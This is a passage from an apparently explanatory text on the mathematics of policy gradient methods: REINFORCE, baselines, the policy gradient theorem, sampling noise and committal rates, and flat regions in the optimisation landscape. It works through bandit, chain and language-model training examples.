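where α is the step size, r the reward, and b a baseline, which can be zero. "Characteristic eligibility" is his name for the score. He proved that if all weights share one step size, the average update is exactly α times the gradient of expected reward. If the step sizes differ between weights but are all positive, the average update may not point along the gradient, but it still points uphill, and it vanishes only where the gradient does. One of his examples is a unit that outputs y = 1 with probability p = σ(w·x) and y = 0 otherwise, and with b = 0 its update is αr(y − p)x. With a constant input x = 1, this unit is the two-armed bandit.

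### Why the environment's probabilities drop out

The probability of a trajectory is a product of start, policy and transition factors, so its logarithm is a sum:

log Pr_θ(τ) = log ρ(s₀) + Σ_t log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) + Σ_t log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Neither ρ nor P contains θ. Their gradients are zero, and only the policy terms survive:

∇log Pr_θ(τ) = Σ_t ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

An engineer training a robot to open doors can therefore compute the score vector without knowing how the hinges work. The hinges still affect the estimate, because they determine which trajectories occur and what rewards they yield. When the environment responds to the policy, ∇log P_θ does not vanish at this step and becomes one of the extra terms in performative reinforcement learning.

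For the language model, the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Backpropagation, the standard method for differentiating a neural network, computes the gradient of this log-probability the same way it would for a response written by a person. This gradient, ∇log π_θ(y | x), also appears in the supervised update, as Davis and Recht point out. In the batch of eight answers to 17 × 24, the estimated gradient of the success probability p_θ(x) is one eighth of the sum of these gradients for the three correct responses. Supervised learning on those three responses would use one third of the same sum.

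The same weights produce every token, and Williams handled this with an argument he called unfolding in time. He replaced the network with a chain of copies, one per step, and treated each copy's weights as separate parameters that happen to have equal values. The slope of expected return with respect to a shared weight is then the sum of the slopes with respect to its copies. A program needs only one running total per weight, which it can update during the episode, before the reward arrives.

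### When the gradient may move inside the sum

The second line of the derivation moved ∇ inside the sum over trajectories. This is valid when there are finitely many trajectories and each probability is differentiable, as in the bandit, the chain and a language model with a maximum response length. A robot arm that can apply any torque in a range has a continuum of trajectories, so the sum becomes an integral and the step needs a justification. For episodes with at most T steps, Lehmann justifies it with the Leibniz integral rule, assuming that the rewards, the gradient of the policy and the gradient of the action values are all bounded.

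Bounded episodes are sufficient for the exchange but not necessary. The machine that gives a reward of 1 per step until the policy fails to press a button is an example. If the policy presses with probability σ(θ), the expected return is 1 + e^θ, with slope e^θ. Episodes can be arbitrarily long, but near any given θ the probability of a long one shrinks fast enough for the exchange to hold.

The exchange can fail even in a very small problem, depending on where θ enters. In Ng and Jordan's construction, the random numbers are fixed and the policy compares them with thresholds that depend on θ. At θ = (0, 0), both thresholds in the two-step chain are 0.5, and one of the four scenarios earns the reward. Raising both thresholds to 0.51 changes no outcome, because none of the eight random numbers lies between 0.5 and 0.51, so the estimate stays at 0.25 and its slope is zero. More scenarios make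 the steps finer, but each scenario's return is still 0 or 1 and has slope zero except at its jumps. The average of these slopes is zero, whereas J = σ(θ₁)σ(θ₂) has a slope of 0.125 with respect to each parameter at θ = (0, 0).

The log-derivative trick avoids the problem because θ appears only in the probabilities, which vary smoothly, and not in the outcomes, which jump. Williams also describes cases where an algorithm can differentiate through the outcome. For example, a unit that draws its output from a normal distribution can compute it as the mean plus the standard deviation times a random number, so the output is a smooth function of both parameters. He points out that this approach does not work in general for a unit whose output is 0 or 1. Choosing a token is also discrete.

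### What leaves the average unchanged

In any state, the policy's action probabilities add up to 1 whatever θ is, so their gradients add up to zero:

Σ_a π_θ(a | s) ∇log π_θ(a | s) = Σ_a ∇π_θ(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

The average score vector is therefore zero. In the bandit, p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(−p) = 0. It follows that subtracting any constant b from the reward leaves the average estimate alone, because

E[(R − b) ∇log π_θ] = ∇J − b · 0 = ∇J

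The constant changes what each pull contributes, however. At p = 0.5 the bandit gives:

| Baseline b | Contribution of a pull of arm 1 | Contribution of a pull of arm 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.35 | 0.075 |
| 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 100 | −49.5 | 49.65 | 0.075 |

With b = 0.85, the policy's average payout, each pull gives the exact slope. With b = 100, the estimates vary so much that a learner would need an enormous number of pulls to find it. Engineers use baselines to reduce this variation, and the proof shows that even a bad baseline doesn't change the function whose gradient the average update follows.

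The baseline b must not depend on the current action. Williams allows, for instance, a running average of past rewards that excludes the current one. If b were the current reward itself, R − b would always be zero and the policy would never change.

A common, milder violation is to subtract the batch average from the rewards. For the eight answers to 17 × 24, this gives each correct answer a weight of 1 − 3/8 = 5/8 and each wrong answer −3/8. Each response's own reward is part of that average, so the baseline depends on the response. The other seven rewards are independent of the response, so subtracting their share doesn't change the average estimate, but subtracting the response's own share removes one eighth of the gradient. The average estimate is therefore 7/8 of ∇J, which has the right direction but is slightly too short.

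The zero-mean argument also shows which rewards an action should get credit for. Multiplying out the trajectory formula pairs every reward with every action's score vector, including rewards that arrived before the action. Suppose we add a reward of 1 to the chain for taking action 1 in state 1. The agent already has this reward when it acts in state 2, so the reward is a constant with respect to that later action. A constant times the mean score is zero, so we can drop the earlier rewards and multiply each score vector only by the rewards from that step onwards.

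Williams noticed this possibility for rewards that depend only on earlier inputs and outputs. He suggested treating an episode of k steps as k overlapping learning problems, all starting at the beginning of the episode, but left out the details. With the earlier rewards dropped, the gradient becomes

∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t Gₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where Gₜ is the total reward from step t to the end.

### The policy gradient theorem

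Each score vector now multiplies the reward that follows one action. The average of that reward is the action value Q(s, a), the expected reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The value V(s) is the expected reward from s when the policy also chooses the first action. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues proved a formula for the gradient in terms of action values in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. Their proof doesn't use whole trajectories, and it makes the role of the states easier to see.

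It starts from two identities. The value of a state is the average of its action values, and an action value is the expected immediate reward r(s, a) plus the value of wherever the action leads:

V(s) = Σ_a π_θ(a | s) Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The product rule applied to the formula for V gives

∇V(s) = Σ_a ∇π_θ(a | s) Q(s, a) + Σ_a π_θ(a | s) ∇Q(s, a)

Write φ(s) for the part with ∇π. Since r and P do not contain θ, ∇Q(s, a) is just the average of ∇V(s′) over the next states. Let P_π(s → s′) be the probability that the policy moves the agent from s to s′ in one step. Then

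∇V(s) = φ(s) + Σ_s′ P_π(s → s′) ∇V(s′)

The unknown ∇V appears on both sides, but on the right it belongs to states one step later. We can substitute the same equation for ∇V(s′), then for the states after that, and so on. Each substitution leaves behind φ for the states at that step, weighted by the probability of being there. The leftover ∇V term moves further into the future until the episode ends, when it is zero. Adding everything up from the start distribution gives

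∇J(θ) = Σ_s η(s) Σ_a ∇π_θ(a | s) Q(s, a)

where η(s) is the average number of visits to state s per episode. With discounting, a visit at step t counts γᵗ, a factor that much practical code leaves out, with consequences for what the update follows.

Sutton and colleagues prove the same formula for the average reward per step in a task without episodes, and that proof needs no unrolling. In this setting V measures how much reward a state promises above the long-run average J, and the identities above give, for every state,

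∇J = φ(s) + Σ_s′ P_π(s → s′) ∇V(s′) − ∇V(s)

We now average both sides over the policy's long-run state distribution. The next state has the same distribution as the current one, so the two ∇V terms cancel, leaving the average of φ(s).

### Both ways round the chain

The two-step chain is small enough to check the theorem by hand. Write σ₁ and σ₂ for the probabilities of taking action 1 in states 1 and 2. Differentiating J = σ₁σ₂ directly gives

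∂J/∂θ₁ = σ₁(1 − σ₁)σ₂ and ∂J/∂θ₂ = σ₁σ₂(1 − σ₂)

The theorem uses state visits and action values. Every episode visits state 1 once. Action 1 there leads to state 2, where the policy earns the reward with probability σ₂, so Q = σ₂. Action 2 ends the episode, so Q = 0. Raising θ₁ increases the probability of action 1 at the rate σ₁(1 − σ₁), so the partial derivative with respect to θ₁ is 1 × σ₁(1 − σ₁) × σ₂. An episode visits state 2 with probability σ₁. Action 1 there has Q = 1 and action 2 has Q = 0, so the partial derivative with respect to θ₂ is σ₁ × σ₂(1 − σ₂) × 1. Nota and Thomas get the same two expressions for this chain in the undiscounted case.

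| θ₁ | θ₂ | Visits to state 2 per episode | Q of action 1 in state 1 | ∂J/∂θ₁ | ∂J/∂θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| −2 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.092 | 0.013 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.220 | 0.052 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.052 | 0.220 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.092 | 0.092 |

The trajectory formula also gives the same gradient. Only one trajectory earns a reward. Its probability is σ₁σ₂ and its score vector is (1 − σ₁, 1 − σ₂), and their product gives both partial derivatives.

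If one parameter controls both states, as the shared weights of a network do, J becomes σ² and its slope is 2σ²(1 − σ). The theorem gives σ(1 − σ) × σ from state 1 and σ × σ(1 − σ) from state 2, which add up to the same slope. This is the smallest case of Williams's unfolding argument.

### The derivative that seems to be missing

The visit counts η(s) depend on θ, and in the chain η(2) is σ₁. Yet the theorem contains η and no ∇η. Lehmann notes that the gradient of J is not obvious at first because changing the policy also changes the distribution of states. Sutton and colleagues call the absence of a ∇η term the key aspect of the result, and say it is convenient for estimating the gradient from samples.

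The policy gradient theorem is an exact equation for the slope of J, so it accounts for the policy's influence on its own data, including which states the policy visits. Retraining in performative prediction does ignore the model's influence on its data, because it treats the current data distribution as given.

Writing the expected return in another way shows where the effect has gone. Let r_π(s) be the average immediate reward that the policy earns in state s. Expected return is the sum, over all states, of visits times immediate reward, J = Σ_s η(s) r_π(s). The product rule then gives

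∇J = Σ_s ∇η(s) r_π(s) + Σ_s η(s) ∇r_π(s)

This formula contains the gradient of the visits, ∇η, explicitly. Its other term, with ∇r_π, counts only immediate rewards. The policy gradient theorem has no ∇η, but it uses Q, which is the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. The immediate-reward part of Q reproduces the term with ∇r_π. Both formulas are exact, so the next-state part must equal the term with ∇η. The value of an action therefore includes the benefit of leading to good states.

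In the chain, state 1 gives no reward, so J = η(2) × σ₂, and θ₁ affects J only by changing how often the agent reaches state 2. This frequency changes with θ₁ at the rate σ₁(1 − σ₁), and each visit has an expected reward of σ₂, so the slope is σ₁(1 − σ₁)σ₂. The theorem assigns this product to state 1, as the change in the probability of action 1 times its action value. An algorithm that ignored the change in visits and credited each action only with its immediate reward would compute a slope of zero for θ₁ everywhere, so it would never learn to go on to state 2.

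Kämmerer's version of the proof shows the same thing with matrices. He writes the values of all states as one vector, which satisfies

V = r_π + γP_πV

where P_π now stands for the whole table of state-to-state probabilities under the policy. Differentiating gives

∇V = ∇r_π + γ(∇P_π)V + γP_π∇V

The term (∇P_π)V is the change in the policy's transition probabilities, multiplied by the values of the states they lead to. Adding ∇r_π and factoring out ∇π leaves Q. In the chain, the only nonzero entry of ∇P_π is σ₁(1 − σ₁), for the move from state 1 to state 2, and it multiplies V(2) = σ₂.

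The visit counts still have to be right. Lehmann writes the theorem with the visits scaled to add up to 1, which multiplies the formula by the average episode length. He notes that implementations commonly leave this factor out and let the step size account for it. But the factor is constant only for a given policy. In the chain, the average length is 1 + σ₁, which is 1.5 at θ = (0, 0) and 1.88 at (2, 2). Leaving it out changes the size of each step but not its direction.

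### Action values from samples or from a fitted function

The learner isn't given the action values, so REINFORCE uses the return that followed each action, whose average is Q. Sutton and colleagues also proved that the gradient stays exact when a fitted function f(s, a) replaces Q, if f satisfies two conditions. First, the gradient of f with respect to its weights must equal the score vector ∇log π_θ(a | s), as it does when f is a weighted sum of that vector's components. Second, the least-squares fit of f must have converged on states and actions from the current policy.

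For the bandit, such a function has one weight w and gives w(1 − p) for arm 1 and −wp for arm 2. The best fit to the payouts is w = 0.3, whatever p is. At p = 0.5 the fitted values are 0.15 and −0.15, which are far from the payouts of 1 and 0.7 but differ by the same 0.3. Putting them into the theorem gives 0.25 × 0.15 + (−0.25) × (−0.15) = 0.075, the exact gradient. The gradient depends only on the differences between action values in a state, and f needs to capture only the part of those differences that the policy's parameters can act on. In practice engineers usually fit a separate neural network that meets neither condition, so their gradient estimates are generally biased.

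### The slope at one point

The derivation requires samples from the policy whose gradient we want. Suppose the learner has moved from θ = 2 to θ = 0 but reuses a batch from θ = 2, in which 88% of the pulls are of arm 1. Averaging payout times score, with the scores computed at θ = 0, gives 0.88 × 0.5 − 0.12 × 0.35, or about 0.40, but the true slope is 0.075. If both arms paid 1, the true slope would be zero, and the old batch would still give about 0.38. The learner would keep raising the probability of arm 1 only because the old policy pulled it often.

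Gradient estimates from fresh samples at θ = 0 average 0.075, the slope the curve 0.7 + 0.3σ(θ) had there before the first pull. A learner that doesn't know the payouts needs new data after every step because the step moves θ to another point on the same curve, where the slope is different.

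## What sampling noise does to a training run

A learner that draws a fresh batch at every step provably gets the right gradient on average at each step, but the average over many runs need not follow the path of exact gradient ascent. After one update, different runs have different parameters, and the average of their gradients is not, in general, the gradient at their average parameters.

### One step and two steps

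If the bandit learner starts at θ = 0 and updates after every pull with step size α, its first update is either +0.5α or −0.35α without a baseline. With the baseline of 0.85, the first update is always +0.075α, the average of those two values.

The consequences are easy to see with a large step size, α = 4. Exact ascent moves to θ = 0.3. The learner without a baseline moves to 2 or −1.4 with equal probability, so its average position is also 0.3. The next exact step from 0.3 is 0.29, but the average next step is 0.13 from 2 and 0.19 from −1.4, because the slope 0.3p(1 − p) is smaller at both points.

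| | Exact ascent | One pull per step, no baseline (average over runs) |
|---|---|---|
| θ after one step | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| J after one step | 0.872 | 0.862 |
| θ after two steps | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| J after two steps | 0.893 | 0.869 |

After one step, the runs at θ = −1.4 and θ = 2 have an average θ of 0.3, which matches the θ of the third run. After two steps, the average no longer matches. The average performance of the two runs is already lower than that of the third run after one step, because J is curved and the run at −1.4 loses more than the run at 2 gains.

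Optimisation theory has a standard way to charge for this. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, quote the usual guarantee for one noisy step:

E[J(θₜ₊₁)] − J(θₜ) ≥ (α − Lα²/2) ‖E[g]‖² − (Lα²/2) Var[g]

Here g is the gradient estimate and L bounds how fast the slope of J can change. Variance adds a penalty that grows with α², so halving the step size quarters the penalty and roughly halves the gain. On this account, a baseline helps because it reduces Var[g]. For two arms with fixed payouts, one baseline, here b = 1 − 0.3p, removes the variance completely. Every pull then moves θ by exactly 0.3p(1 − p)α, so the run is exact gradient ascent. The learner would need to know both payouts to compute this baseline.

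The guarantee covers one step from a known θ. Over many steps, the noise also changes which data the learner sees next.

### Pulls that make themselves more likely

All payouts in the bandit are positive, so without a baseline any pull raises the probability of the arm pulled. A learner that happens to pull arm 2, which pays 0.7, becomes more likely to pull it again. The table shows the effect of a single pull at different points, with α = 1. The last column is the standard deviation of the update.

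| p | Move after pulling arm 1 | Move after pulling arm 2 | Average move | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.99 | −0.007 | 0.003 | 0.099 |
| 0.1 | +0.90 | −0.07 | 0.027 | 0.291 |
| 0.5 | +0.50 | −0.35 | 0.075 | 0.425 |
| 0.9 | +0.10 | −0.63 | 0.027 | 0.219 |
| 0.99 | +0.01 | −0.693 | 0.003 | 0.070 |

The noise shrinks as the policy nears certainty about either arm, but the slope shrinks faster. The noise falls roughly with the square root of p(1 − p), while the slope falls with p(1 − p) itself. At p = 0.5, a learner needs to average about 32 pulls to reduce the noise to the size of the slope, and at p = 0.01 it needs about 1,100.

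The row for p = 0.01 also shows that an unbiased gradient estimate can still make a run worse. Ninety-nine pulls in a hundred push θ slightly the wrong way, and the hundredth pushes it far enough the right way to make the average correct. Until a run gets one of those rare pulls, θ keeps drifting the wrong way, and if it drifts fast enough, the rare pull may never come.

### Equal noise, different endings

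The effect of sampling noise depends on the algorithm. The natural policy gradient rescales each update to allow for how strongly the parameters affect the policy. Biologists know its exact form as the replicator equation. In the two-armed bandit, where p is the probability of pulling arm 1, this means dividing the plain gradient by p(1 − p). The exact step is then 0.3α at every θ, whereas the plain gradient is slow near p = 0 even without noise. When estimated from one pull, however, the natural gradient moves θ by α/p after arm 1 and by −0.7α/(1 − p) after arm 2. At p = 0.01 those steps are +100α and −0.71α, and their variance grows without limit as p approaches 0.

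Chung and colleagues compared baselines that give this algorithm's updates the same mean and variance. Their two arms have fixed rewards of 1 and 0. The baseline 1 − p minimizes the variance, and adding ε to it raises the variance as much as subtracting ε does. At p = 0.5, ε = −2 gives an update of +5α after the good arm and −3α after the bad one, while ε = +2 gives −3α after the good arm and +5α after the bad one. In both cases the mean update is +α and the standard deviation is 4α.

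The low baseline makes the learner repeat whatever it has just done. The high one makes it back away. Chung and colleagues prove that:

- for ε below −1, the run has a positive probability of pulling the bad arm forever;
- for ε between −1 and 1, the policy converges in probability to the good arm;
- for ε of 1 or more, θ eventually exceeds any given level, but may fall back.

No formula that contains only the mean and the variance can separate the first case from the last.

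Reducing the variance of the gradient estimate can even lead to a worse policy. Suppose three arms pay 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy starts out uniform. The minimum-variance baseline is then about 0.57. The middle arm pays more than that, so pulling it raises its probability. Repeated pulls lower the baseline towards 0.5, which increases the middle arm's advantage over it, and the run settles on that arm with positive probability. Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 has higher variance but leads to the best arm with probability 1, because every pull then favours the best arm. In one paper's plots, 15 runs start with about 88% of the probability on the arm that pays nothing. Some runs ended on the middle arm with the minimum-variance baseline, and some did with a baseline 0.5 lower. No runs ended there with a baseline 0.5 higher than the minimum-variance one, or with the policy's average payout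 as the baseline.

The effect also appeared in a 10 × 10 grid of four rooms, with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the rooms next to the starting room and a goal worth 1 in the farthest room. With a baseline 1 below the minimum-variance value, the natural gradient got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Policies trained with low baselines also lost their randomness sooner. Equal shifts of the baseline up and down made little difference to the plain gradient in this grid, and the authors say that they do not fully understand why the two algorithms differ.

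Suppose a separate rule chooses the arms, giving every arm at least a minimum probability, and the learner reweights the payouts so that its average update stays the same. The natural gradient then converges in probability to the best arm with any bounded baseline, as long as the minimum probability shrinks more slowly than 1/√t, where t is the number of updates. J is also unchanged, so the trouble comes from letting the current policy decide which data arrive.

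Chung and colleagues end by suggesting that it may not be enough to treat reinforcement learning as black-box optimisation of a function J(θ), since the current parameters influence all later ones through the data. This matters for predicting a run, because the outcome can depend on details of the noise that are not in J or its slope, even when J is fixed and the slope estimates are unbiased at every θ.

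### How fast an algorithm commits

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) defines a measure of premature commitment called the committal rate. To find the rate for an action, the paper assumes that the learner, by bad luck, samples that action at every step. If the total probability of all other actions then falls like 1/t^κ, where t is the number of steps, the committal rate is κ. If it falls exponentially, the rate is infinite.

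The bandit shows why κ = 1 is the dividing line. If a run starts at p = 0.5 with α = 1 and no baseline, and every pull is arm 2, the natural gradient moves p from 0.5 to 0.20, 0.09, 0.045 and 0.022, after which p roughly halves with each pull. The probability of pulling arm 2 again approaches 1 so quickly that the product of these probabilities converges to about 0.33 rather than zero, so about a third of runs never try the better arm. With α = 0.1, that fraction falls to about 1 in 5,000, but it leaves out any runs that try the better arm and still converge to arm 2.

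Under the plain gradient, an unlucky run of arm 2 pulls changes the policy more and more slowly, because each pull moves θ by only 0.7p, where p is the probability of pulling arm 1. This probability is about 0.13 after 10 such pulls, 0.014 after 100 and 0.0014 after 1,000. Because p falls only about as fast as 1/t, the chance that a learner has still not pulled arm 1 tends to zero. That chance is about 4% after 10 pulls and roughly 1 in 20,000 after 1,000.

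Mei and colleagues prove the general version. No algorithm that samples from its own policy can be certain of reaching the best action if its committal rate for some worse action exceeds 1. The natural gradient without a baseline has an infinite rate and fails with positive probability, and so does a version of the plain gradient that rescales every step to the same length. The plain softmax gradient has a rate of 1 and converges in probability to the best action, with an expected shortfall that falls at least as fast as 1/√t. (A softmax policy gives each action its own parameter and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that parameter.)

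These theorems assume a single state, one best action, and payouts that are positive and noise-free. A rate of 1 or less is not sufficient, since an algorithm that never changes θ has a rate of 0 but learns nothing.

Sampling noise reverses the ranking of algorithms. With exact gradients, the natural gradient's shortfall shrinks exponentially, while the plain gradient's shrinks only like 1/t. With sampled gradients, Mei and colleagues show a trade-off between speed and reliability for any algorithm that treats the best action and some worse one alike when it commits to an action, and that never does worse by sampling the best one. Such an algorithm can converge to the best action with certainty at a rate no better than 1/t, or it can converge faster but sometimes settle on the wrong action.

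They use this to explain why the same reinforcement-learning code often succeeds with one random seed and fails with another. Two popular algorithms, TRPO and PPO, descend from the natural gradient, so on this view the failures are a tradeoff for speed, and the remedy is to run several copies and keep the best. If each copy fails a third of the time, all four of four copies fail about once in 81 attempts. The remedy is sound, but the explanation is more speculative because it extends a result for a single state and one pull per update to algorithms that use large batches and learned baselines.

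*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the natural gradient converges to the best action with probability 1, even when rewards are noisy, if the baseline is the policy's true average reward. Lower variance cannot be the reason, because the variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline. Instead, the baseline makes each pull of an arm count for less as the policy comes to favor that arm. In the three-arm example, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.90 and 0.09, the average reward is 0.64, so a pull of the middle arm counts as only 0.06 better than expected. At 0.001, 0.99 and 0.009, it counts as 0.006 better. Without a baseline, it would count as 0.7 each time. This effect reduces the committal rate from infinity to exactly 1.

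Learning can still be very slow under that guarantee. In a simulation from the same paper, with 20 actions and very noisy payouts, the policy began with 88% of its probability on an action worth 0.95, while the best was worth 0.97. Its average payout stayed near 0.95 for about 8 million updates before rising. The theorem also requires the true average payout and, for noisy payouts, a step size computed from the true mean of the sampled action, neither of which a real learner has.

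### Small steps

Smaller steps reduce noise relative to progress. The classical Robbins–Monro conditions require the step sizes to add up to infinity, which lets the learner travel any distance, and their squares to add up to a finite number, which limits the total noise it can accumulate. Step sizes of 1/t satisfy both conditions.

For the plain gradient with two arms, Chung and colleagues prove convergence to the better arm under these conditions for any bounded baseline, even with noisy payouts. They write θ after t steps as its starting value, plus the sum of the average updates at the points the run visited, plus the accumulated noise. Under the squares condition, the accumulated noise converges to a finite value. Every average update is positive, so their sum either converges or grows without limit. If it converged, θ would approach a finite point where the slope is positive. But the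 step sizes sum to infinity, so the average updates would then sum to infinity too, which is a contradiction. So θ grows without limit and p goes to 1.

The published proof differs slightly in treating the gap between θ and its average over all runs as pure noise. That is right for the natural gradient, whose average update here is the same at every θ, but wrong for the plain gradient, whose average update depends on θ. The error again comes from confusing one step with a whole run, which the split above avoids.

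With a small constant step size, the run stays close to the gradient flow, the smooth path that θ would trace if it moved continuously along ∇J. Suppose the learner replaces the single step with α = 4 with many small steps whose sizes add up to 4. Exact ascent moves θ by about 0.3 over those steps. The standard deviation of the total change in θ is 1.7 for one step of size 4, about 0.17 for a hundred steps of 0.04, and about 0.017 for ten thousand steps of 0.0004. This noise falls with the square root of the step size, so for small enough steps nearly every run looks like exact ascent.

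This closeness holds over a fixed stretch of the path, but the interesting failures happen over long ones. The theory also gives little information about how long ascent takes. Exact ascent from θ = −3 back to 0 would take more than 10³⁷ steps with step sizes of 1/t, but about 7,500 with step sizes of 1/t^0.6, which satisfy the same two conditions. In general, the conditions guarantee only that the slope goes to zero. In the bandit, the slope goes to zero at both ends, so proving convergence to the right end took a separate argument. That argument relied on there being a single parameter whose average update always points toward that end, which is not the case in networks with shared weights.

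### What is different about supervised noise

Like policy-gradient training, supervised training has noise that depends on θ, and its average outcome differs from that of exact gradient descent. The difference is that in policy-gradient training θ also determines the distribution from which the data are sampled, while in supervised training that distribution is fixed.

Suppose a supervised learner trains the same one-parameter policy on a file in which 80% of the entries name arm 1 and the rest name arm 2. The usual loss is −log p for an arm 1 entry and −log(1 − p) for an arm 2 entry, so the first moves θ by 1 − p and the second by −p. These are the same score vectors that the reinforcement learner uses. At p = 0.01, an entry for arm 1 raises θ by 0.99, as much as a pull of arm 1 does in the bandit. But the supervised learner draws an arm 1 entry 80% of the time, while the reinforcement learner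 pulls arm 1 only 1% of the time.

In supervised training, θ affects how far each example moves the parameters but not how often the example is sampled. In reinforcement learning, it affects both. A supervised learner at a bad θ still samples the examples that contradict it at the same rate as before, but a reinforcement learner can reach a policy under which those examples almost never occur.

### Noise in language-model training

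The eight sampled answers to 17 × 24 are a small batch from an enormous set of possible responses. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, describe how common estimators use such a batch. Plain REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 has high variance and ignores the wrong answers. The leave-one-out method subtracts the average reward of the other responses from each response's reward. With three of eight correct, a correct answer gets 1 − 2/7 = 5/7 and a wrong one gets −3/7. The estimate stays unbiased, its variance is lower, and the wrong answers contribute to it.

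A baseline cannot make up for correct answers that the model did not produce. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, eight samples contain no correct answer 92% of the time. The leave-one-out update for that prompt is zero in those batches and large in the rest. This is the same case as the row for p = 0.01, except that a wrong answer with a reward of 0 causes no downhill drift when there is no baseline.

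Noise can also narrow the range of responses when the objective has no slope in that direction. Suppose the model always gets 17 × 24 right, sometimes by computing 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 and sometimes by computing 17 × 25 − 17. Both methods earn a reward of 1, so J is flat between them. Without a baseline, each sampled response still makes its own method more likely, and the split between the two drifts at random. The noise is smallest near the ends, so the split tends to stay longer where one method dominates. With the leave-one-out baseline, all eight weights are zero and the split doesn't change. Once some answers are wrong, the correct ones get positive weights again, and which method they use depends on chance.

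The effect of this noise seems to vary over a run. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method that subtracts each prompt's batch average from its rewards and then divides by their standard deviation. They distinguish three phases of training on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH. Rewards vary most in the early phase, when noisy gradients can mute the benefit of the division. The division helped most in the middle phase, and its advantage stopped growing in the last. This pattern held for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but at 7 billion parameters the normalisation methods they compared were statistically indistinguishable. Their convergence theory assumes that the gradient for each chosen prompt is exact, so it covers the noise from choosing prompts but not the noise from sampling answers,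 which is the part that depends on the learner's own policy.

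## Flat regions and cliffs in the landscape

A learner that could compute the exact gradient would avoid the noise that makes training runs diverge, but it would still learn slowly wherever its policy rarely takes the right action. The policy gradient is an average over the policy's own actions, so it weights each action by how often the policy takes it.

### The probability factor

If the answer to 17 × 24 is again a single action, correct with probability p = σ(θ), the reinforcement learner maximises J = p and the supervised learner maximises log p. The score of the correct answer is 1 − p, and the policy gives that answer with probability p, so the slope of J is p(1 − p). The training file supplies the correct answer every time, so the slope of log p is 1 − p.

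The table compares the two. Time here means the sum of the step sizes, so 100 steps of size 0.1 take 10 units.

| p | Slope of J | Slope of log p | Time to reach p = 0.5, ascending J | Time to reach p = 0.5, ascending log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 13 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 1,013 | 7.9 |

The supervised slope is twice as steep at p = 0.5 and a thousand times as steep at p = 0.001.

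The times follow from the gradient flow. When the bandit's two payouts differ by Δ, θ moves at the speed of the slope, p(1 − p)Δ. A change in θ changes p at the rate p(1 − p), and the chain rule multiplies the two:

dp/dt = p(1 − p) × p(1 − p)Δ = p²(1 − p)²Δ

When p is small, this is about p²Δ, which means that 1/p falls at the constant rate Δ. The time to escape from a small starting value p₀ is therefore about 1/(p₀Δ). Integrating exactly gives the time to reach p = 0.5:

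T = (1/Δ) [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)]

With Δ = 0.3, gradient flow on the policy-gradient objective takes 361 units of time to reach p = 1/2 from p₀ = 0.01, and 3,376 from p₀ = 0.001. For the supervised learner, dp/dt is p(1 − p)², so the time grows only like the logarithm of 1/p₀.

With rewards of 1 and 0, a policy that starts at p = 0.001 takes about 1,000 units of time to reach p = 0.1, then only 13 more to reach 0.5. A plot of the average reward would stay nearly flat for a long time and then rise sharply, even though the policy climbs the same smooth curve throughout.

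### The same function in other coordinates

The bandit's expected return is the straight line 0.7 + 0.3p when plotted against p instead of θ, so it has no flat region. If the parameter were p itself, the score for a pull of arm 1 would be 1/p, which exactly cancels the pull's probability p in the expected gradient. With the logistic function, the score is 1 − p, which never exceeds 1, so the gradient is small when p is small. The natural gradient also removes the flat region. It moves θ at the constant speed 0.3 and gets from p = 0.01 to 0.5 in about 15 units of time. Arm 1 is still rarely pulled at small p under either change, so a learner that has to sample makes faster progress on average but has higher variance.

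The flat region is therefore a property of J and the chosen parameters together. It was there before training began, and only θ moves during training. Even though J is fixed, the dependence of the data on the learner affects exact ascent as well as the estimate of the gradient, so exact ascent does not behave as if the data came from a fixed file. In the table, both learners have exact gradients and the same best policy, but starting from p = 0.01, one takes about 20 times as long as the other.

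### Three arms, and a detour

With two arms, exact ascent always raises the probability of the better one. With three it can lower it for a while. For a softmax policy, the slope for each arm's parameter is

∂J/∂θ_a = π(a) (r(a) − J)

where π(a) is the arm's probability, r(a) its payout and J the policy's average payout. An arm's parameter moves at a speed equal to its probability times its advantage.

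Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, ran exact gradient ascent on a softmax policy over three arms with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 iterations. With the first two probabilities swapped, it took more than 7,000 iterations to move away from the 0.9 arm. At this second start, the best arm's parameter rises at 0.01 × 0.851 = 0.0085 and the 0.9 arm's at 0.05 × 0.751 = 0.038, so the policy first moves toward the 0.9 arm.

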